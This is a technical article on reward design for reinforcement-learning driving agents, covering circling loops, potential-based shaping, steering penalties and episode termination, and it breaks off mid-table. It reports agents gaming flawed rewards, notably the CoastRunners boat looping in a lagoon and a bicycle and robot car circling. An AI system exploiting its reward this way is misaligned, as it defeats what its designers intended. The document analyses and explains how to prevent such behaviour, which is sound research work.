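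A loop whose rewards add up to a positive total is not always worth driving. Each lap is 188 metres long, so circling earns only about a third as much per metre as driving straight to the goal. The straight drive ends after earning 1,000 points, though, and a car circling at 10 metres per second passes that total after a little over five minutes. Discounting can make the straight drive worth more. With ten steps per second and $\gamma = 0.99$, the straight drive is worth about 100 points at the start, compared with less than 50 for endless circling.

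Driving in circles earns the same reward repeatedly only if the whole state repeats, not just the car's position on the map. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the car has a list of up to eight waypoints, and reaching one makes the next one current, so driving back to an old waypoint earns nothing. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* removes each car from the scene when it reaches its goal, so it cannot collect the goal reward twice. On a racetrack, the designer wants loops to earn positive reward, because every lap is a loop.

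### The bicycle that circled its starting point

In the classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program first to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998).

*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes how a program learned just to balance the bicycle. At every step the program chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight, and its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run, none of the first 151 rides got further than 7 metres. On average, the program fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds.

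Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded their program for riding a bicycle towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. In their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, and they recognised that their reward encouraged this.

Circling earned some reward, but a straight ride would have earned about three times as much per metre, so the reward is only part of the explanation. The rest is probably physical. A bicycle in a steady turn leans at an angle whose tangent is $v^2/(gr)$, where $v$ is its speed, $r$ the radius of the turn and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 km/h, a circle with a radius of 20 metres needs a lean of about 2 degrees, and one with a radius of 50 metres about 1 degree. A program that holds a slight, constant lean therefore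 rides a wide circle, which is a stable way to stay upright. To ride straight, it has to keep the lean at zero on average.

*It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* (Cook, 2004) supports this reading. It describes an earlier reinforcement-learning bicycle, apparently this one, that needed 1,700 practice rides and still could not ride in a straight line. Riding has since become easier to learn. *CycleRL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a detailed physics simulator to train a controller designed to work on real bicycles.

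Randløv and Alstrøm call these their "first experiments", which implies that they later penalised riding away from the goal. They also used two networks, one to balance and one to steer towards a target 1,000 metres away. If the penalty for moving away equalled the reward for moving closer, riding in a circle would earn no net reward, but a program that could only ride in circles would still have to learn to ride straight.

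*Shaping*, a university lecture by Parr (2024), gives a slightly different version of the bicycle story. In this version the extra reward is for balancing, which would make it a survival bonus, and the bicycle may circle forever if turning towards the goal risks a fall. Because a bicycle cannot easily stand still, riding in circles is its closest equivalent to parking.

### The boat in the lagoon

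OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that circled much more successfully. OpenAI trained it on CoastRunners, a video game in which human players try to finish a boat race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets laid out on the route, not for moving along the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal racing benchmark and assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race.

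The agent found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. The agent still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

The boat could keep collecting reward by looping because the targets reappeared. If they had stayed down, the boat would have returned to the same place, but the game would have been in a different state, and a second lap would have earned no reward.

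The boat circled because circling scored higher than racing. Its timing took skill, so difficulty with steering cannot explain the behavior, though poor riding may explain why the bicycle circled. Better training on the same score could only have made the boat better at circling.

OpenAI suggested learning from recordings of human players, most of whom would try to finish the race, and having people judge the agent's episodes or share control with it. It thought even a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. It also suggested inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but warned that an agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly infer that the penalty is small everywhere. OpenAI reported no test of these ideas on the boat.

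*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems and distinguishes agents that exploit a flawed reward from agents that break the intended limits of their environment. The boat exploited a flawed reward, since everything it did was legal in the game. Sixteen of the 26 accounts had never been documented before, so published cases probably understate how often agents behave in these ways.

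### Speed without direction

A speed reward is a progress reward that ignores direction. Speed added up over time is distance travelled, so a car that earns 1 point per metre gets 188 points for a lap of the 30-metre-radius circle, the same as for driving 188 metres towards its destination.

In open space, this reward gives a car no incentive to reach a destination. If arriving ends the episode, the reward discourages arriving, as a survival bonus does.

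Multiplying the speed by the cosine of the angle between the car's heading and the road makes the reward depend on direction. The cosine is 1 when the car points along the road, 0 when it points across and −1 when it points backwards, so the gains and losses cancel over a full circle on a straight road. Jaritz and colleagues' rally reward, described earlier, has this form. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* (2021) describes a similar reward from earlier racing work, based on the car's speed along a reference line with a penalty for straying sideways.

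Other designs count only distance along the road. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024) rewards each metre of progress along the centre of the track, but only while the car is on the racing surface. Some also end the episode if the car turns round. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) does this and gives a penalty of 10.

*Sim-to-real reinforcement learning applied to end-to-end vehicle control* (2020) proposes two rewards for a small robot car. The first is clearly safe from circling because it counts distance along the right-hand lane only while the robot stays in it. The second combines a reward for facing the right way with a reward for the speed of the faster wheel. A robot turning in a tight circle has one fast wheel, so it would earn the wheel-speed reward all the way round. Whether circling would earn a net reward depends on how much the robot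 lost by facing the wrong way for part of each turn. This risk is inferred from the formula, and no one reported seeing the behavior.

### Why a narrow track makes the same reward safe

Asperti and Del Brutto (2022) deliberately made speed the only regular reward in MicroRacer, a simple racing simulator for teaching reinforcement learning. The simulator draws a new circular track for each episode, and the car observes only its own speed and 19 distances to the borders ahead. The car cannot tell where it is on the track or which way round it is going, so a reward for direction would depend on something it cannot observe.

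The track supplies the direction instead. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a car's tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The fastest it can drive round a circle of radius $r$ is then $\sqrt{8r}$ metres per second:

| Where the car drives | Radius | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| In a circle on a track 10 metres wide | 5 m at most | 6.3 m/s |
| Round a gentle bend on the same track | 50 m | 20 m/s |
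| In a circle on an open field | 50 m | 20 m/s |

On the narrow track, circling on the spot earns less than a third as much reward per second as driving round the bend, but on the open field it earns just as much.

MicroRacer has a similar limit on how sharply the car can steer at high speed. It also ends the episode with a penalty if the car leaves the track or drives too slowly, which makes driving in a slow, tight circle even riskier. Users can turn off the steering limit and the low-speed rule, which makes the reward depend much more on the shape of the track.

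Asperti and Del Brutto defend their simple reward by arguing that specially designed rewards can easily lead agents to poor strategies. Their argument is reasonable on a walled track, but the walls also help prevent poor strategies. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a simulated car also receives a reward equal to its current speed at every step. The map has narrow corridors along the top, right and bottom where the car cannot turn at high speed. In an empty car park, the same reward would encourage the car to drive in circles.

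### The forward-speed fix in highway-env

The Farama Foundation's code for highway-env's motorway task now bases the speed reward on forward speed, calculated as the car's speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading. A comment in the code recommends this over using speed alone and cites issue 268 in the project's public list of problems and questions. The comment shows that the developers recognised a flaw in the old reward, but it does not mention a car driving in circles.

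With the default settings, the speed term rises from 0 at 20 metres per second to its full value at 30. Under the old formula, a car at 30 metres per second would earn the full amount whichever way it pointed. Now the term shrinks as that car turns away from the road's direction and reaches zero at about 48 degrees.

This reward does not quite pass the closed-path check, because the code never lets the speed term fall below zero. A car that turned full circle at 30 metres per second would earn some reward while facing roughly forwards and lose none while facing back. Averaged over the circle, it would earn about 18% of the full speed term. Driving straight earns more than five times as much, so the car has little to gain by circling.

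The car would also struggle to fit the circle onto the road. With the tyres assumed above, a circle at 30 metres per second needs a radius of more than 110 metres, but the default road has only four lanes. The current code gives no reward to a car off the road. On this motorway, the old formula's failure to penalise swerving between lanes probably mattered more than any encouragement it gave to drive in full circles.

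Other published rewards also give a small positive return for driving in circles. MetaDrive's progress term accounts for the road's direction, so a full circle adds nothing to it, but the separate speed term still adds 0.05 per step at 40 km/h. A circling car would need about 4,400 steps to match the undiscounted return from a 200-metre trip at one metre per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it could never match the trip's discounted return.

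The self-play reward has an even smaller loop. One term rewards a moving car for pointing along the lane and never falls below zero, while another penalises it for pointing the wrong way. Training gives each car a random penalty weight. For about one car in 22, this weight is so low that driving a full circle would earn slightly more reward from the first term than the penalty would take away. The gain is at most 0.0007 per second, about one-seventieth of what a car earns by reaching waypoints on schedule, and the penalty for leaving the lane centre would reduce it further.

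### Shaping that no loop can exploit

Signed progress sums to zero round a loop because each step earns the difference between two distances, and the differences cancel when the car returns. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general method. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Minus the distance to the goal is a common choice. When the car moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives its ordinary reward plus a shaping reward:

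$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Klassen gives an example without discounting ($\gamma = 1$). A bicycle moves along a row of four positions leading to a goal with a reward of 100, and each move before the goal has a reward of −1. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 to the reward for each move toward the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. It can collect more reward by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

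Now suppose the designer gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 instead. Moving forward still earns 2, but moving back loses 4. Going forward and then back loses 2 in total, as it did before shaping.

The same cancellation works over a whole episode, even with discounting. If the car passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the shaping rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

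Every potential between the first and the last cancels, because it appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final potential is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, which depends only on where the car started. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and keeps their ranking the same. Klassen points out that a near-optimal policy also stays near-optimal.

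Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment. Some of these rewards are still harmless on some roads, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

Penalties can change the best policy, as bonuses can. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed used reward shaping, and four of those 13 penalised the car for being away from the lane centre. If the penalty applies at every step, a car cannot gain reward by driving in circles off-centre. But the penalties do not add up to zero over a loop, so they can still change the best policy, as when the rally car stayed in the middle of the track instead of taking the racing line.

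### Why the last state needs a potential of zero

If the shaping potential differs between the ways an episode can end, it can change which ending is best. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two goals, worth 0 and 100. If the potential is 0 at the start, 1,000 at the worthless goal and 10 at the valuable one, then without discounting the shaped returns are 1,000 and 110, so the agent picks the worthless goal. Setting the potential to zero at both goals restores the returns to 0 and 100.

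For a car, the two endings might be arriving and crashing. Suppose the car starts 1,000 metres from the goal and the potential is minus the remaining distance in metres, again without discounting. If the car arrives, its shaping rewards add up to 1,000. If it crashes 600 metres short of the goal and the crashed state keeps its potential of −600, they add up to 400. If the crashed state instead has a potential of zero, as the theorem requires, the last step adds another 600 and the total is again 1,000.

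A bonus of 600 for crashing gives the crash no advantage, because every episode from that start collects the same 1,000. The collision penalty and the goal bonus therefore have to make arriving better than crashing.

An ordinary progress reward therefore discourages crashing as well as guiding the learner, as in Jaeger and colleagues' route-completion reward. A designer who replaces such a reward with strict potential-based shaping removes the incentive to avoid crashing and has to provide it some other way.

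The zero applies only to termination. After a truncation, the car's last state keeps its usual potential.

### Signed progress with discounting

Many designers leave out the $\gamma$ in the shaping formula and simply reward the change in distance. Parr mentions that people sometimes skip the discount in practice. The difference is easy to write down:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = [\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + (1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$$

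The part in square brackets is proper shaping, and the last part is an extra reward at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and minus the distance to the goal as the potential, this extra reward is −10 per step when the car is 1,000 metres from the goal and −1 per step at 100 metres. Plain signed progress therefore includes a hidden living penalty that shrinks as the car gets closer.

With discounting, a circle also no longer earns exactly zero. A car that starts at the far side of the 30-metre circle gains its 60 points first and loses them later, when they count for less. At one metre per step, the lap is worth about 23 points at the start. The car would get about 38 by driving half the lap and stopping at the point nearest the goal, and far more by driving on towards the goal. Circling is never the best choice for a car that can stop at that point, so signed progress remains a good defence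 against it.

A reward for each metre the car gets closer to the goal can go wrong on a detour. Suppose the car has to drive 200 metres directly away from the goal to reach a motorway, and then 1,200 metres towards it. Without discounting, the trip earns 1,000 points. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one metre per step, the first 200 metres lose about 87 points, and the remaining 1,200 gain only about 13 because later rewards are discounted more. Unless the rest of the reward outweighs this net loss of about 73 points, the car earns more by staying parked. Measuring distance along the route, as CARLA's original reward did, removes the problem because the detour then counts as progress from the start.

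With $\gamma$ included, the discounted shaping rewards for the detour add up to 1,000. Shaping also gives the car no reason to prefer parking at the start. A parked car earns 10 points per step from shaping, which resembles a large survival bonus, but the discounted total is also 1,000 if it stays there forever.

A good potential can make learning much easier. If each state's potential equalled the best return available from it, the learner would have no state values left to estimate. In a grid world where each step gives a reward of -1, Ng and colleagues based the potential on an estimate of the steps remaining to the goal. A bad potential cannot change the best policy, but Parr warns that it can waste the agent's exploration and slow training.

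The practical benefit of potential-based shaping may be modest. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot and found that the robot learned only marginally faster, but that learning was much less sensitive to changes in the size of the shaping rewards. A driving researcher who has to balance half a dozen reward terms might value that more than faster learning.

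### When the underlying reward is wrong

Adding potential-based shaping to a reward does not change which policy is best under that reward, even if that policy is terrible. If OpenAI had added a potential-based reward for progress round the course to the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon would still have scored higher than finishing. Shaping also would not stop the early crashes on the example road with a living penalty of 1. Fixing these cases requires changing the underlying reward or the rules of the task.

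A small physical robot car drove in circles without any progress reward. *Problem and Setup*, a developer's log on the hobbyist site Hackaday, describes how the robot learned to drive round an apartment using a single camera. It moved at a fixed speed of about 40 centimetres per second, and the learner controlled only the steering. The robot received a penalty for hitting something and no reward for driving.

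The agent first learned to drive in tight circles, which it could do forever wherever it had enough room. The developer had wanted it to drive for as long as possible without hitting anything, and admitted that circling was correct for the problem as stated.

The closed-path check would not have flagged this reward, since the total reward for a lap was exactly zero. But zero was the highest return the robot could get, and driving in tight circles was an easy way to get it. Potential-based shaping would have left driving in circles among the best policies.

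The developer added a small penalty that kept growing unless the robot drove straight, and limited how much the steering could change from one camera frame to the next. The penalty was deliberately not potential-based, because it had to change which policy was best. After these changes, the robot steered smoothly and usually drove straight for longer. It learned to avoid some of the obstacles in the apartment but not new ones, and changes in daylight still disrupted its driving.

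## Weaving, reversing and repeated overtaking

A car can also stay on the road but waste motion by weaving from side to side, driving back and forth, or dropping behind another car to overtake it again. Weaving can persist because the reward does not depend on steering. Driving back and forth can increase the total reward if the car earns reward for moving forwards and loses none for moving backwards. Repeated overtaking can also increase it if each pass earns a new bonus.

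### Weaving when steering is free

AWS's sample reward for staying inside the borders gives 1 per step regardless of steering, so it doesn't discourage weaving. If the episode ends after a lap, weaving even earns slightly more, as slow driving does, because the lap takes more steps. A car that zigzags at 20 degrees to either side of the track's direction travels 6% further.

AWS publishes another sample reward to reduce zig-zagging. The car earns 1 per step if its distance from the centre line is within 10% of the track's width, 0.5 if it is within 25%, and 0.1 if it is further out but still on the track. If the car steers by more than 15 degrees, the code multiplies the reward by 0.8. AWS says this helps prevent zig-zags but gives no measurements.

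With the default settings, this penalty misses some of the weaving. AWS lists the default steering choices as 0, 15 and 30 degrees to either side, and the penalty applies only above 15 degrees. A car can therefore swing between 15 degrees left and 15 degrees right without losing any reward, as long as it stays near the centre line. According to a comment in the code, users should adapt the threshold to their own steering choices. The penalty is mild enough to allow necessary steering, because a car that turns at 30 degrees to stay near the centre earns 0.8, while one that drifts outwards earns 0.5 or less.

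The reward may not be the main cause of weaving in physical cars. In an article reprinted in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *AWS DeepRacer*, Lars Ludvigsen, an experienced competitor, writes that most models swing left and right on the straights. The possible causes he lists are real steering that responds differently from the simulator's, poor calibration, and a lack of small steering angles to damp a swing.

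Ludvigsen kept the progress-based reward from virtual racing but corrected the simulated steering, added steering choices of 2.5 and 5 degrees, and allowed higher speeds when the car steered straight. At the 2024 championship, the car drove straight on the upper straight, although it took corners less tightly than in training. Ludvigsen made several changes at once, and the higher speeds made steering straight more rewarding under a progress reward. Still, the result suggests that weaving can be reduced without a steering penalty.

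### Tests of rewards for smooth steering

Merton, Delamore and colleagues (2024) come close to a controlled test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Local Path Following of an Autonomous Formula SAE*. They trained a simulated student racing car to steer round a 400-metre track marked with cones, at a constant 4 metres per second. In the simplest version of the reward, the car earned 1 for each step it stayed between the cones. Another version added a bonus that doubled whenever the change in steering angle halved, up to a cap.

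With the bonus, the car needed 528 episodes instead of 362 before it could complete five laps in a row, and the researchers saw no improvement in smoothness. They blame the network's lack of memory. The network received the positions of nearby cones but not the previous steering angle, so its input did not show which action would keep the wheel steady. Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by including the previous steering command in their racing agent's input.

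Merton and colleagues judged the effect of the bonus by eye and measured steering only for their final cars. The car trained without the bonus had a mean steering acceleration of 57.3 degrees per second squared, compared with 4.4 for a conventional controller. The controller had an advantage, because it followed a stored centre line while the learned car relied on noisy cone positions. A car trained to imitate the controller weaved less but still had a steering acceleration of 54.7, so the reward's failure to distinguish smooth driving from weaving probably does not explain all of the jerkiness.

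In a racing competition, Mares, Podgorski and Reid (2024), in *Learn 2 Rage*, saw a car weave under a reward for progress and for avoiding the track's edges. It strongly favoured the centre of the track and kept swinging from one side of it to the other. They added a steering penalty, which they print as

$$-\frac{s\alpha^4}{10}$$

The paper describes $\alpha$ as the speed and $s$ as the steering input, but steering to one side would then earn reward, so $\alpha$ is probably the steering input and $s$ the speed. If so, the penalty hardly affects gentle weaving, because steering at 20% of the maximum incurs only 1/625 of the penalty for steering at the maximum.

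Mares and colleagues also added a penalty for spending a long time in each section of the track. The changes seemed to improve the return, but no version completed the track without a safety infraction. They report no measure of weaving before or after the changes. Neither study therefore shows that a steering reward or penalty reduces weaving.

### Paid forwards, free backwards

Suppose a car moves one metre per step, earns 1 for each metre forwards and loses nothing for reversing:

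| Step | Movement | Reward if reversing is free | Reward if reversing costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forwards | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Backwards | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | Forwards | 1 | 1 |
| Total | One metre forwards | 2 | 1 |

The car has advanced one metre but earned reward for two. After the first two steps, it is back at its starting point with a net reward of 1, so the reward fails the closed-path check described for circling.

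Driving forwards for all three steps would earn 3, so shuttling earns less than driving on along an open road. It can earn more just short of the goal, where driving on ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no time limit, shuttling there forever gives a return of about 50. Unless the goal bonus is above about 49, the car gets the highest return by driving almost the whole way and then going back and forth in front of the finish. A real car would earn less because it takes time to stop and change direction, and an agent that cannot select reverse gear could not do this at all.

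This is a calculation, and no one reported seeing it happen. Fuchs and colleagues' reward rules it out, apart from small effects of discounting, because it measures progress as the signed change in position along the centre line. *Vision based driving agent for race car simulation environments* (2025) adds penalties for episodes that end because the car turned back or moved backwards. Including both conditions is sensible because a car can reverse while still facing forwards.

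### Can a car profit from the same overtake twice?

A bonus for an event can create a loop if the car can make the event happen again. A reward by Min and colleagues (2019) for motorway driving looks vulnerable. As Knox and colleagues describe it, the car gains 0.5 for each overtake and loses 0.25 for each lane change and 10 for a collision. At every step it also earns

$$\frac{v-40}{40}$$

where $v$ is its speed, between 40 and 80 km/h.

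Suppose the car overtakes a vehicle in the next lane, slows until that vehicle has passed, and then overtakes it again. It never changes lane, so it gains another 0.5 with each overtake. With one lane change per overtake, it would still gain 0.25 from these two terms.

Because of the speed term, this loses more reward than it gains. Slowing from 80 to 60 km/h reduces the reward by 0.5 per frame, so a single frame at the lower speed cancels the bonus. Knox and colleagues assume 30 frames per second because the first author did not know the length of a step. At that rate, the car loses 15 per second. If the other vehicle travels at 70 km/h, the car takes 3.6 seconds to fall back by 10 metres and loses 54.

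That figure compares equal times. Without discounting, comparing equal distances is fairer because the episode ends after a fixed length of road. The slow car covers 60 metres in those 3.6 seconds and earns a reward of 54. At 80 km/h it would have earned 81 over the same distance, so the loss is 27, still more than fifty times the bonus. The assumed frame rate hardly affects the conclusion, since even at one step per second the loss would be 0.9 and the bonus 0.5.

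The bonus does little to encourage ordinary overtaking either. Knox and colleagues assume 17 overtakes per kilometre, with one lane change each. The overtakes and lane changes together add about 4 to the return, while driving the kilometre at 80 km/h adds 1,350.

Repeated overtaking could increase the total reward if, for example, the bonus were much larger or the speed term much smaller. The car could also collect the bonus repeatedly without slowing down if the other vehicle kept changing speed and passing it. The simplest fix is to penalize the car for being overtaken. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes such a reward for the racing agent GT Sophy, which gains reward for passing opponents and loses reward when they pass it. If the two amounts are equal, losing a place and regaining it earns nothing overall.

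### Speed terms and target speeds

The speed term protects Min and colleagues' reward from the overtaking loop, but a speed term can also encourage a car to drive too fast. Santara, Rudra and colleagues (2020), in *MADRaS*, a driving simulator built on TORCS, limit it with a target speed. At each step the car earns

$$\min\left(1, \frac{d}{s_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance covered in that step and $s_{\text{target}}$ is the distance it would cover at the target speed. The car earns more as it speeds up to the target, but nothing extra beyond it. Santara and colleagues say this stops the agent from maximising its reward by driving fast and crashing instead of finishing.

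Whether fast crashes pay depends on discounting. Without it, a plain distance reward favours finishing, since a crash halfway earns only half the distance. With discounting, a fast crash can earn more. Suppose a car can drive at the target speed indefinitely, but at twice that speed it crashes after 200 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted returns, before any collision penalty, are:

| What the car does | Without a cap | With a cap |
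|---|---|---|
| Drives at the target speed indefinitely | 100 | 100 |
| Drives at twice the target speed and crashes | 173 | 87 |

A collision penalty of 10 would reduce the fast car's return by only 1.3, because it comes 200 steps later and is discounted. The cap reverses the order of the returns.

The term also discourages driving above the target speed, even when that is safe. In MADRaS, where the simulator takes a new action every 0.02 seconds, a 5 km lap at a target speed of 100 km/h takes 9,000 steps and earns a reward of 9,000 from this term. At 125 km/h, the lap takes 7,200 steps and earns 7,200. Santara and colleagues add a bonus for average speed over a completed lap, but it is only 0.25 larger at the higher speed. Without discounting, the target therefore acts as a speed limit, which is useful on a public road but slows the agent in a race.

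Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, use a stricter version for a car crossing a roundabout. The speed term equals the car's speed up to 5 metres per second, and above that it equals 10 minus the car's speed. Driving at 7 metres per second earns 3, the same as driving at 3, and the term is negative above 10. Even with this term, their best agent reached the goal in only 58% of tests in dense traffic, and almost all the failures were collisions with the vehicle in front. Chen and colleagues attribute these collisions to the agent's input, which showed other vehicles' speeds only indirectly.

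Fuchs and colleagues wanted the fastest possible lap, so a target speed would make little sense for them. They point out that discounting weakens the incentive to brake. Without a penalty for touching walls, their cars did not brake for sharp bends and ground along the walls instead. A fixed penalty either had no effect or made the cars brake fully and stand still, depending on its size. The researchers then made the penalty proportional to the square of the speed. The resulting agent beat the best lap times of more than 50,000 human players.

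### What steering penalties do in bends

A penalty on the steering angle also applies when the car has to steer. *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing* tested one on a simulated model racing car. The researchers expected it to produce the path of least curvature, which is usually close to the fastest line. Instead, the car stayed in the middle of the track and took a long path through the corners.

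| Reward during the lap | Lap time on an empty track | Lap time with obstacles | Laps completed with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 s | 11.1 s | 99.8% |
| Steering penalty | 9.8 s | 10.2 s | 97.0% |
| Speed along a low-curvature line, minus distance from it | 8.5 s | 8.8 s | 94.3% |

The car lapped faster with the steering penalty than with no racing reward, but it took a long way round both obstacles and corners.

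The formula helps explain the poor cornering. The penalty was proportional to the steering angle. At a given speed, a car on a wide line needs about half the steering angle of a car on a line twice as tight, but holds it for twice as long. The total penalty is therefore about the same for both lines and does little to encourage the wide one. With a penalty on the square of the angle, the total penalty for the wide line would be roughly half that for the tighter line.

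Chen and colleagues penalise the square of the steering angle, but the penalty is tiny. Steering at 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees, subtracts 0.011 from the reward at each step, while driving at 5 metres per second adds 5. The penalty should barely affect how the car takes the roundabout, and it should do equally little to stop weaving.

Penalising changes in the angle separates bends from weaving much better. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) subtracts an amount proportional to the change in steering angle at each step. Suppose one car holds 0.2 radians through a bend for 50 steps, while another weaves on a straight, switching between 0.2 radians left and right every five steps. Both start and finish with the wheel straight:

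| | Penalty on the angle | Penalty on changes in the angle |
|---|---|---|
| Steady bend | 10 | 0.4 |
| Weaving | 10 | 4 |

The same agent also receives a penalty for inconsistent steering over a short period. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) keeps both penalties and limits each steering change to 3 degrees.

Evasive manoeuvres are harder to exempt from penalties because they need large, quick changes. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* penalises steering rates only above the highest rate in its human demonstrations. Normal racing corrections are therefore not penalised, but an emergency swerve could still exceed the limit if the demonstrations contained no emergencies.

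Knox and colleagues similarly object that penalties for changing lane discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian or vehicle that is behaving unpredictably. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the penalty. In Min and colleagues' reward, the penalty is 0.25 for a lane change and 10 for a collision. Considering only these penalties, changing lane is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of a crash by more than 2.5 percentage points. But a crash also ends the episode, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ a car at 80 km/h can lose up to about 100 in future speed reward. With a loss that large, the car should change lane to avoid even a 0.25% risk.

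## Rules that end an episode act as hidden rewards

Min and colleagues penalize a collision by 10, but a collision can also lose the agent up to about 100 in future speed reward. This second loss isn't written into their reward function. It arises because the learner counts no reward after the episode's last step.

As explained earlier, a termination removes the second term of the learner's target:

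$$y = \begin{cases} R + \gamma V(\text{next state}) & \text{if the episode continues} \\ R & \text{if it terminates} \end{cases}$$

The two lines differ by $\gamma V(\text{next state})$, so ending an episode has the same effect as subtracting that amount from the last reward. This is a fine if the car would have gone on to earn reward, and a gift if it would have gone on to lose reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision penalty of 20 and a drive that would otherwise continue indefinitely, the amounts are:

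| Reward per ordinary step | Value of driving on | What the ending adds | Total effect of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | −49.5 | −69.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| −0.5 | −50 | 49.5 | 29.5 |

The same penalty and rule deter crashes in the first row, but in the last row they give the car the incentive to crash early described above.

The hidden reward also changes during training, because $V$ is the learner's estimate. With positive rewards, an untrained policy has little future reward to lose, so the penalty for ending the episode starts small and grows as the policy improves. With negative rewards, the worst policies gain the most from ending the episode, because they avoid the most negative reward.

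### Stopping the clock on a good lap

The fine is hardest to justify when a step limit that isn't part of the task interrupts a good lap.

Short episodes make this much worse. Suppose every step earns 1 and the car cannot observe how much time is left. With $\gamma = 0.99$, driving on is worth 100. If one step in every $N$ is a last step with the wrong target, the learned value settles at

$$V = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1 - 1/N)}$$

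This gives 83 for episodes of 500 steps but only 17 for episodes of 20 steps. With 20-step episodes, the learner behaves as if its discount factor were 0.94, which is short-sighted for a car that has to brake before a bend.

*Formula RL* (Remonda, Krebs and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of handling the step limit in TORCS. Episodes ended when the car reached the step limit, left the track, moved backwards or made slow progress. At first, the target for all these endings was the reward alone. The researchers then used the ordinary target, with bootstrapping, at the step limit and kept the reward alone for the other endings.

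They trained cars with and without bootstrapping on a simple semi-oval track and averaged the results over ten runs. The training reward reached a higher maximum with bootstrapping. They published this result only as a curve, for one version of their algorithm on their easiest track, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit is elsewhere. They call the change essential when episodes last only a few steps, as in training on a single corner, and the calculation above supports this claim.

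### Underestimating the ending on purpose

For endings that really are failures, a different guess from zero may work better. Kobayashi (2023), in *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, points out that zero is neutral only if rewards average about zero. Otherwise it favours or discourages every ending, good or bad:

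| | The ending is a failure | The ending is a success |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards mostly positive | Discouraged, which helps | Discouraged, so the agent may put off finishing |
| Rewards mostly negative | Encouraged, so the agent may fail on purpose | Encouraged, which helps |

Kobayashi considers the bottom left case by far the worst, because the agent repeats its failure instead of looking for better behavior. An agent that is too reluctant to finish at least keeps exploring.

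The proposed remedy is to make the ending look slightly worse than carrying on, whatever the sign of the rewards. The learner starts from the ordinary target, using the critic's estimate for the state in which the episode stopped, and subtracts a correction $U$ that is never negative:

$$y = R + \gamma V' - U$$

Here $V$ is the critic's estimate for the state before the last step and $V'$ its estimate for the state after it. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and Kobayashi's default setting, the correction is, to within 2%,

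$$U \approx \frac{1}{8}\left(|V' - V| + \left|\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - V\right|\right)$$

Both gaps are close to zero when little is changing, such as when a time limit interrupts steady driving, so the correction nearly disappears. A sudden failure usually makes at least one gap large.

Suppose the ring-road car loses 0.5 on every step, so that $V$ and $V'$ are both −50, and a crash brings a further penalty of 1. If the value after the ending is set to zero, the target for the crash is −1.5, far better than the −50 for driving on. Kobayashi's target for the crash is about −1.5 − 49.5 − 12.3 = −63.3, which makes driving on the better choice. Nobody has reported trying Kobayashi's target on this car.

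Kobayashi tested the method on simulated robots, including a double pendulum that an agent had to keep upright. Each step earned up to 10. In a second version Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, so that none was positive. With one of the two learning algorithms, the average scores over 12 training runs, measured on the original scale, were:

| Value assumed after an ending | Positive rewards | Negative rewards |
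|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8,662 | 36 |
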